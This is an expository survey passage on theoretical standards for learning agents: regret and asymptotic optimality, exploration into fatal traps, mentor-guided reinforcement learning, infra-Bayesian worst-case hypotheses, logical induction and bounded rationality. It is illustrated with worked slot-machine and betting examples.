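Leike proved that in a recoverable environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The proof compares the agent with any rival policy by their value, meaning their discounted future reward. Recoverability implies that the best value available from the agent's position is eventually close to the best available from the rival's. Asymptotic optimality implies that the agent's own value is close to the best available from its position. So from some step t₀ onwards, the rival's value exceeds the agent's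 by at most a small amount ε.

Regret counts all rewards equally, so the last part of the proof turns discounted values into plain totals. The regret over T steps comes to at most about

t₀ + ε(T − t₀) + a term proportional to the effective horizon

The agent can lose at most one point a turn before t₀, and roughly ε a turn afterwards. With t₀ = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000,000, the first two terms come to about 11,000, or 1.1% of T. Leike assumes the horizon grows more slowly than time, so the last term also becomes negligible. Since the argument works for any ε, the average loss goes to 0. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

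Low regret doesn't guarantee eventual optimality. An agent that plays the bad slot machine on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has very low regret. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below the best possible on each of those turns, so the gap never converges to 0.

Leike ends by comparing all the standards that people had proposed for agents in general environments.

| Standard | Difficulty or result |
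|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy has it |
| Highest Legg-Hutter score | Depends heavily on the prior |
| Asymptotic optimality | Thompson sampling has it, AIXI does not |
| Sublinear regret | Impossible in general, possible with recoverability |

Leike concluded that asymptotic optimality is the only standard on the list that is both objective and nontrivial. By "objective" he meant that it doesn't depend on a prior, and it is nontrivial because some agents meet it and others don't. It still depends on a discount function and a class of environments that includes the true one, so it is objective only once someone has chosen those. Leike did not think he had found the right standard, and wrote that the main question of his chapter remained unanswered.

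### Everything before the limit

One reason for Leike's doubts is that asymptotic optimality allows an agent to behave arbitrarily badly for any finite time. A policy that acts at random for a billion years and then switches to Thompson sampling still meets the standard, and in a recoverable environment its regret is even sublinear. This makes the standard an odd one for an agent that discounts, since such an agent cares most about the near future, which the standard does not constrain. Leike would have preferred finite-time guarantees, but they are impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

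An agent can also lose a lot of reward by meeting the standard. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. Suppose there are 101 machines and the first pays 0.99. If the agent has no idea which of the other hundred pays 1, and its discount factor is 0.9, the policy with the highest expected value is to play the first machine forever. This policy's regret is one point per hundred turns. Thompson sampling tries about 50 other machines before it finds the one that pays 1, losing about 50 points. It would need roughly 5,000 turns to make up the loss. It is the better policy only by a standard that ignores everything before the limit, and most people who expected to play a few hundred times would choose the first machine.

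### Exploration that kills

Trying out slot machines doesn't kill the player, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a reward. In a phrasing Toby Ord suggested to Leike, either the agent gets caught in a trap or it isn't asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues formalised and proved this. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, if an agent is strongly optimal, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call "incapacitated".

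The proof starts from the fact that the agent can't rule out any computable environment. Suppose it stops trying some course of action after the tenth attempt. There is a computable environment that looks exactly like the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt would be far from optimal there. To be optimal in every environment, the agent must therefore keep trying every computable course of action in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If a course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

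One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have had to jump, but he never did, so he could never be sure that he wasn't missing out.

"Incapacitated" covers some harmless cases, such as a chess program that has no means of destroying itself. The word seems fair for an agent in the physical world, because almost anything that can act freely there can also get itself destroyed. A slightly weaker form of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues count Thompson sampling among these, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it was one. Cohen and colleagues also state that Thompson sampling and Inq both try everything in the way the proof requires, even if bliss is available.

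AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues call that reasonable. On this view, Orseau's result that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal is not much of a criticism. But when AIXI stops exploring depends on its prior. It could stop before the fatal experiment, but it could also stop too late, or before it has learned anything useful.

### Asking someone who knows the traps

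Much of the theory of learning agents avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is riskier than most simplifying assumptions, because an algorithm designed for a world without traps does nothing to avoid the mistakes that would be catastrophic in a world with them. An algorithm that assumes the wrong kind of noise, by contrast, usually does only a little worse in practice.

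Another approach is to give the agent an adviser. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent either act itself or have the adviser act in its place. In the two-door example, the agent hands over the first decision. An adviser who knows which door is the trap takes the other one, so the agent has no regret in either environment.

The adviser doesn't have to be an expert at the task. In an earlier set-up, the adviser had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other action. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the adviser still has to avoid traps but needs only some chance of choosing the best action. As Cohen and colleagues describe the method, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the adviser take that action in that state. It can then do better than the adviser by working out which of those actions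 yields the most reward.

Kosoy proved a regret bound for this arrangement without assuming that the environment has no traps or that the agent can restart after a failure. The agent uses a variant of Thompson sampling, with an added routine for deciding when to hand over control. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and agents with finitely many hypotheses. The algorithm also has to be tuned in advance to how far ahead the agent should look.

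An agent can't wait to watch a mentor in every state if the world is too large for it to see the same state twice. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for such worlds. It considers all computable environments and lets a mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, it earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it lets the mentor act goes to 0. This guarantee is more modest than Kosoy's, since a poor mentor may earn little. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, though, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

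Both methods replace the missing prior with somebody else's knowledge of what is dangerous. A surgeon or a pilot can supply that knowledge within her own field. Cohen and colleagues think a mentor may also protect an agent from dangers she couldn't recognise, because some fatal sequences of actions are so complicated or unfamiliar that she would never happen to try them. That protection lasts only while the mentor is choosing the actions. For an agent with no adviser, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps "a big open question" and says that learning theory has no good account of what the agent should do.

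## Worst-case standards when the true environment is not among the hypotheses

The guarantees for learning agents so far have depended on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI satisfies this assumption in any computable world, but only because it considers every computable environment, which no real machine can do.

A real machine has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the machine can do in total. The world contains that machine, along with people and other machines that may be just as complicated, so an exact description of the world won't be among its hypotheses. Kosoy gives this argument on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She also argues that if an agent could predict exactly what it was about to do, it could do the opposite and make the prediction false.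 She says Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner doesn't always have to simulate a process to recognise it. Suppose a box takes in a network and returns either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to one another, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits a network in which every node is linked to every other, it can tell at once from the answer which kind of box it is. The reply in the same discussion was that such cases are rare. It is very unlikely that anyone could find a list of hypotheses that is practical to write down, is feasible to learn from, and includes an exact description of the universe.

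### A Bayesian with the wrong hypotheses

A Bayesian agent will eventually make accurate predictions about the results of the policy it follows if its prior gives the true environment some weight, but otherwise it may never do so.

The same essay illustrates this with a forecaster who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2) (Laplace's rule of succession). If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast settles at 1/2, which is the best this forecaster can do. Suppose instead that the coin gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads, and so on. After the 16 heads there have been 21 heads in 31 flips, so the forecast is 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails, which lowers the forecast to about 1/3, and then 64 heads follow. The forecast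 never settles, and whenever the coin switches sides, it favors the wrong one.

An agent with low regret under all its hypotheses can also behave foolishly when the true environment is not among them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that loses nothing by taking action X and one point by taking action Y. Under all its hypotheses, each observation is a 0 or a 1 with fixed odds. Its policy is to take Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch to X forever when the pattern breaks. With fixed odds the pattern soon breaks, so the expected total loss is only about two points. If the observations always alternate, the agent loses a point every turn forever. A regret bound doesn't exclude this policy, even though no sensible designer would choose it.

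### Two rules for a set of probabilities

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, an agent has no good basis for choosing a single probability distribution. It can instead use a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions. The set is usually convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. For a single event, it is an interval of probabilities.

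Suppose a bet pays 10 with probability p, and the agent knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8. It can take the bet or a sure payment of 4. Under the *maximin* rule, the agent chooses the option with the best worst case. The bet's worst case is p = 0.2, where its expected payoff is 2, so the agent takes the sure 4.

*Minimax regret* looks at how much each option could fall short of the better one, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

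| | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.8 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Sure payment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bet's largest regret is 2, when p = 0.2 and the agent could have had 4. The sure payment's largest regret is 4, when p = 0.8 and the bet was worth 8. The bet is therefore the better choice under minimax regret.

Both rules use the same interval, so we can't use the evidence behind it to decide which is right. If p is fixed and the agent can watch the bet many times, the interval may shrink until all of it is above or below 0.4, and then the rules agree. Until then, the agent needs some other reason to care more about a low payoff or more about a missed opportunity.

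Each rule can also give strange advice. If the sure payment were only 2.01, maximin would still prefer it to a bet that might be worth 8. Minimax regret can change its choice when someone adds an option that it doesn't take. Suppose the agent can also bet on the opposite outcome, which pays 10 with probability 1 − p. Now each bet has a largest regret of 6, because it could be worth 2 when the other is worth 8. The sure payment still has a largest regret of 4, so it becomes the choice. (This assumes that the agent can't toss a coin to choose between the two bets, which would be worth 5 whatever p is.)

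### A hypothesis that leaves things out

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, applies maximin to agents that learn. In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), Kosoy had already used convex sets of distributions for prediction. She described the setting as falling between one where the forecaster's list of hypotheses includes the truth and one where the truth could be anything.

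In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Kosoy's example on AXRP is a world that produces an endless string of bits in which every second bit is 0. An ordinary hypothesis must also give probabilities for the other bits, which may follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to compute. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions that make every second bit 0, with no assumption about the others.

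When the agent also acts, a hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. On each round, an imagined opponent can pick any distribution from that set, and the choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats this as a zero-sum game between the agent and the opponent.

The value of an action under M is its expected reward if the opponent picks the worst distribution in M(a). The value of M itself, V(M), is the value of the best action:

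V(M) = maxₐ min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward]

If M says only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8 on every round, then V(M) is 4 in the example above.

The agent can also have a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does. It takes the worst case within each set and then averages these values using the prior.

Finally, regret compares the agent's earnings with V(M). Over T rounds,

R(M, T) = max over environments that fit M of [T × V(M) − expected total reward]

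Suppose the agent plays 1,000 rounds, so the standard for M is 4,000 points. An agent that always takes the bet might earn 7,000 points if p is 0.7 throughout, but would earn only 2,000 if p were 0.2. Both environments fit M, and regret is measured in the worse one, so the agent's regret is 4,000 − 2,000 = 2,000 points.

More than one hypothesis can be true at once. Let M′ be the hypothesis that p is between 0.5 and 0.8, so V(M′) = 5. If p is always 0.7, both M and M′ are true, and an agent with low regret for both has to average almost 5 per round. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret for every hypothesis does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

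This is still less than the best the agent could do. The bet is worth 7 per round, but an agent with only M on its list can take the sure 4 forever and have no regret. The guarantee also requires at least one hypothesis on the list to be true. This is a form of realizability, but it is much easier to satisfy, because a hypothesis can be true without describing everything.

### Updating a set

If an infra-Bayesian agent applied Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set, it could abandon a plan it had good reason to make.

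An urn like the one Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows why. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins 1 point if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and can still win the point by correctly guessing whether it is red or black.

Before the draw, the plan to guess black is worth 2/3, because 60 of the 90 balls win whatever the proportions. The plan to guess red could be worth as little as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls. An agent using maximin therefore plans to guess black. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates in the ordinary way, black could have a probability of 0, if there are no black balls, while red has at least 1/3, so the agent changes its guess to red.

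The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by attaching to each distribution a number that represents the value of the possibilities the observation ruled out. Here that number is the probability of a yellow ball, since yellow would have won the point. The agent adds this number when it compares guesses, so black is again worth 2/3 and red at least 1/3, and the agent keeps to its plan. The same method helps with Newcomb-like problems, in which another party predicts the agent's choice.

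### How fast regret can shrink

Appel and Kosoy asked which lists of such hypotheses an agent can learn, and how quickly. Their main tool is the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses.

Suppose an agent has a forecast of what each action will bring. How it acts determines which rival hypotheses it can tell apart from this forecast. For example, if it always plays one slot machine, it learns nothing about the others, and one of them might be much better. The coefficient measures how much the agent could lose under a hypothesis that is hard to tell apart from its forecast, when the forecast is as unhelpful as possible and the agent responds to it in the best way. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always either act well or learn something useful. The coefficient depends on a number ε that sets how similar two predictions must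 be to count as hard to tell apart.

To handle sets of distributions, Appel and Kosoy changed the test for closeness, so that a hypothesis counts as close to the forecast if the forecast is nearly inside the hypothesis's set. They also replaced the sharp cut-off with a "fuzzy" one, so that the regret of a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but half as much.

They proved that a suitable algorithm has regret of at most

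2T × (coefficient at ε) + terms for forecasting errors

where ε shrinks as T grows. The forecasts come from an imitation prediction market, an idea also used in logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stay far from its set. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No one can keep winning forever, so the forecasts can't go on making either kind of mistake.

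Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm on its least favourable hypothesis. It does not match their upper bound. The comparison below leaves out the difficulty of forecasting.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound grows like | Lower bound grows like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

With a million rounds, the bounds in the middle row are 1,000 and about 32,000 points, ignoring constants. They are still close enough to show when an algorithm can keep regret below T raised to some power less than 1. No algorithm can do this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and forecasting errors grow slowly enough, their algorithm can.

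They worked out two cases in detail. One is *robust linear bandits*, which Kosoy had studied in 2024. In this case, Z numbers specify a hypothesis and are linearly related to the probabilities it allows. The new bound grows with Z instead of the Z² in her earlier bound, and both grow roughly as √T.

In the other case, an agent moves through S states with A actions, in T episodes of H steps each. An opponent can influence every move within the limits of the hypothesis. The regret bound is about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues in 2021, grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better when there are many episodes. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve a √T rate here. Every episode begins from the same state, so the effects of a mistake don't last beyond the episode.

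### The first experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent of this kind. Given a single ordinary distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on two slot machines whose odds could change arbitrarily on every turn. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst cases, but each started certain of one extreme combination of odds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second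 machine. A minimax-regret agent would have too, so the test shows that the infra-Bayesian agent works but gives little reason to prefer it.

A second test was more informative. One machine gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the agent could also lose 1,000 points on any play of the 0.7 machine. (The reported results imply a 1% chance of this loss per play and 100 plays per run.) The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which machine was which, but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents either chose the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling.

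| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
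| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it almost always played the worse machine and lost about 40 points per run as a result. The greedy Bayesian had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs, losing 1,000 points each time. That averages about 15 points per run, which is less than the infra-Bayesian agent lost by being cautious.

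In this test, the Bayesian agents' hypotheses always included the true world, but the bad prior gave it too little weight. The results are therefore evidence about badly chosen weights and don't show what happens when the true environment is missing from the hypotheses. The agent also handles only small problems in which actions don't change the state of the world, and its regret still grew in proportion to time.

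### Is it too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, so it assumes the worst only about things its hypotheses leave open. This avoids a seemingly absurd result of worst-case planning, in which a person would plan the day around a stroke they might have in the next minute. One hypothesis could say that strokes happen to at most one person in a million per minute, and an agent that learned this would plan for a risk no higher than that.

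The agent's behaviour then depends heavily on what those hypotheses leave open. In the slot-machine test, someone chose not to assign a probability to the world being risky, and as a result the agent scored 40 points less per run in safe worlds. The exact limits of a set also matter. If the lower limit for p in the original example rises from 0.39 to 0.41, maximin switches from the sure 4 to the bet. A designer who can't justify a single probability may not be able to justify an exact lower limit either.

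Including many sets makes the choice of any one less important, but the agent then has to handle a very long list. Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and practical to compute with. As evidence, she notes that deep learning does well in many fields with simple algorithms, and that this success probably has a mathematical explanation. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* expresses more doubt that theory can determine which lists are realistic for an agent smaller than its world.

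### The hot stove

The same essay raises a different problem. An agent has learned that touching a hot stove burns its hand, and it has no hypothesis about the weather or finding coins. It plans as if an evil deity controlled everything else. One day the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin. None of its hypotheses explains why such a deity would allow this, and the regret bound no longer gives it any reason not to touch the stove.

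The earlier bet shows why. Suppose the agent's standard is 4 points per round, and unexplained good luck has given it 7 per round for 1,000 rounds. It is now 3,000 points ahead, so it could waste that whole lead and still have no regret.

Better hypotheses can prevent some of these mistakes, even if they describe only part of the world. In one of the essay's examples, the agent loses 10 points for every 1 it observes, and another point whenever it takes a pointless action. The 1s appear on every turn whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. The agent doesn't know this rule, but it has a hypothesis that turns divisible by 4 or 9 always show 0. An opponent limited only by that hypothesis could show slightly more 1s than the real sequence does, so it would give up about 0.6 points per turn by following the real sequence. It would more than recover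 that loss if doing so tricked the agent into the pointless action, which would gain it a full point per turn. An agent with low regret for this hypothesis therefore can't keep falling for the trick.

A general fix is harder to find. One could add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything except the stove, but the average has to be taken over some period. If the period is 100 turns, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually contradict the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to include the length of that life, and the definition of learning no longer works. For example, the agent could test the claim "the stove burns you for half your life and then turns things to gold" only by spending half its life touching the stove.

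Kosoy replied that an agent touching the stove is exploring, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish when they mixed substances to see what would happen. The essayist answered that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and that it is odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee that it will stop touching the stove.

Kosoy then agreed that the bound doesn't rule the behaviour out, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't behave this way for no reason. She had in mind methods like UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays whichever slot machine has the highest optimistic estimate. Such an agent would pick a hypothesis that still seemed plausible and follow the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if this might help under some plausible hypothesis. She also tried to strengthen the standard by requiring the agent to end up with a policy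 that is best for the true hypothesis even with a little added noise. She withdrew this because two hypotheses can both be true and have no best policy in common.

She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never finish learning that the stove always burns. There could always be some way that touching it helps, so the agent has to keep checking. That may be acceptable when the harm is only a burned hand, but the same reasoning led asymptotically optimal agents into fatal traps. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve that problem. An ordinary environment is a hypothesis whose sets have one member each, so the agent that must choose between two locking doors still can't have low regret in both environments.

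## Good decisions under limited computation

An agent can know exactly which environment it is in and still not know what to do, because it hasn't had time to work out what its knowledge implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer whose program we know completely. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and we haven't done the calculation. We would have to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but we could work out the digit just by thinking for long enough. Doubt like that about the digit is called *logical uncertainty*.

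Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. The theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

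Expected utility theory assumes that an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers a choice between 0.6 for certain and a bet that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π. To a logically omniscient agent, the bet is worth exactly 0 or 1. The only way to follow the theory is to calculate the digit and bet if it is a 1, but the calculation is almost certainly too long for any real machine. Most people would treat the digit like a coin toss, value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6. That seems right, but the standard theory gives no justification for valuing the bet at 0.5.

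Omniscience can also produce a contradiction. Suppose option A is worth 0.5, and option B is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem and 0 if it chooses B. An omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it will choose A, then B is worth 1 and it should choose B. If it will choose B, then B is worth 0 and it should choose A. So no deterministic agent can both know the values of its options in this problem and choose the better one.

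The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after accounting for the resources used in deliberation. But deciding how long to think also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this is often harder than the original decision.

### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian propose judging the agent's program instead of its individual actions or lines of thought. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better than its own. Policies are still scored by their expected utility over the possible environments, but the comparison includes only those the machine can carry out in time.

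A chess program could find the best move by searching to the end of the game, but this might take 10^50 times too long, and the program would lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can run only finitely many possible programs, each about 67 million bits long, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal programs for a simpler machine, a mail sorter. It has to read the address on each piece before the next piece arrives. In one of their examples, it has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Its score is the quality of the best procedure it has finished in time, or zero if it has finished none. The expected score of a program that runs a single procedure depends on when the next piece arrives.

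| Deadline | 2-second procedure | 5-second procedure | 7-second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any time from 0 to 10 seconds, equally likely | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

With the random deadline, the most accurate procedure is no longer the best. Running all three procedures in order also scores 0.25, because getting the quick answer first helps when the deadline comes early but delays the better answer.

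Bounded optimality still takes the utility function, the machine and the probabilities of the environments as given. Das notes that it isn't obvious which problems the agent should expect to face, and that even once that is settled, finding the best program is usually intractable. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that bounded optimality moves the decision from the agent to its designer, who may face the same paradoxes.

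Bounded optimality is little help with the bet on the 10^100th digit. If the agent will face only that bet, the bounded-optimal program is "bet" if the digit is a 1 and "take the 0.6" if it is a 0. Both programs run instantly, but the designer still has to know the digit to choose between them, unless she has a justified way to assign it a probability.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

Logical induction is a theory of where such probabilities could come from. Each day, a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences. The reasoner tries to predict which sentences the prover will add.

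Garrabrant and colleagues judge the probabilities by treating them as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and if its probability is 0.3, anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A *trader* is a rule that looks at the day's prices and places orders. It *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time while its possible losses stay limited. The values and losses possible on a given day are those consistent with what the prover has established so far. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

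Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n. A trader can sell these shares and limit its possible losses by waiting for old ones to settle before selling many more. It pays out $1 on about one share in ten, so it earns 20 cents a share on average, or about $200 after 1,000 shares. A logical inductor's prices can't allow unlimited profit at limited risk, so its price must approach 10 cents unless some efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

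Traders prevent other errors too. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so prices must eventually settle. If an efficient program prints a series of theorems with long proofs, the inductor's prices for new theorems must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. A reasoner that gave each theorem a probability of 0 until it was proved would still be right in the end, but a trader could profit by buying the theorems cheaply and waiting. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after checking enough of them.

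Sentences about the inductor's own prices cause no contradiction. Consider a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the reasoner were confident either way, it would be wrong. Over a sequence of such sentences, the inductor's prices get so close to 80 cents that the reasoner can't tell whether each one will be above or below it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. The standard weakens the older requirement that nobody should be able to sell a reasoner a set of bets that is sure to lose. A bookmaker who knew a theorem that the reasoner did not could sell it such bets, so only an omniscient reasoner could meet the older requirement.

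The standard applies to beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions. One could put its prices into the expected utility formula, and when payoffs depend on remote digits of π, this would eventually give sensible advice. It is less reliable when a payoff depends on the agent's own choice. If the agent never takes an option, nothing settles a bet about what that option would have paid, so a mistaken price may never be corrected. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Garrabrant's 2017 argument that the approach fails for reasons like this. Making the agent sometimes choose at random would help, but neither Garrabrant nor Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory of rationality should require it.

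The algorithm is also extremely slow. Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a task needs, and no upper bound on what a reasoner with given resources can do.

### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a standard for choices themselves. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't assign rewards to the options the agent didn't take.

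The standard is relative to a list of *hypotheses*, such as all those that a computer can run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than its own estimate. It *tests* a hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and the hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over its tests, of

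reward − promise

A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also keep testing that hypothesis, and the hypothesis's record in those tests must fall without limit. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts high rewards without evidence that the hypothesis overestimates them.

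Suppose that in each round t the agent can take a sure payment or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 or 0, and the sure payment is 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.3 in even rounds. We assume that nobody can predict the digits better than chance with the computing time available.

| Hypothesis | Promise | Average reward when tested | Record after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | The exact payment | The exact payment | 0 |
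| Bet | 0.49 | 0.5 | About +10 |
| Bet | 0.9 | 0.5 | About −400 |

An agent that always took the sure payment and estimated it correctly would never overestimate, and it would earn 0.45 per round. But in every even round, it would reject a hypothesis's promise of 0.49 in favour of its own estimate of 0.3. The hypothesis's record would rise if the agent tested it often enough and stay the same if the agent stopped testing it, so the agent isn't a BRIA in either case.

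A BRIA can reject the 0.49 hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. The record of the sure-payment hypothesis never falls, so the estimates must also eventually be at least 0.6 in odd rounds. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it must earn an average of at least (0.6 + 0.49)/2, or 0.545, per round. Adding hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raises this lower bound to 0.55. An agent that can't predict the digits can average 0.55 only by taking the sure payment in nearly all odd rounds and betting in nearly all even ones.

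The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis that predicts 0.9, as long as it keeps testing that hypothesis. Here the tests require no extra bets, because the agent already bets in even rounds and each of those bets can also count as a test.

An agent that ignores the promises and follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most on average can end up following a worse one, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose the agent is offered a set of numbers in each round and receives the number it picks. One hypothesis always picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent mostly tests the first when every number is small, and the second when some are large, the second can have the higher average even though the first is better. Promises avoid this because the agent compares what each hypothesis earns with what it promised in the same rounds.

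### An auction between hypotheses

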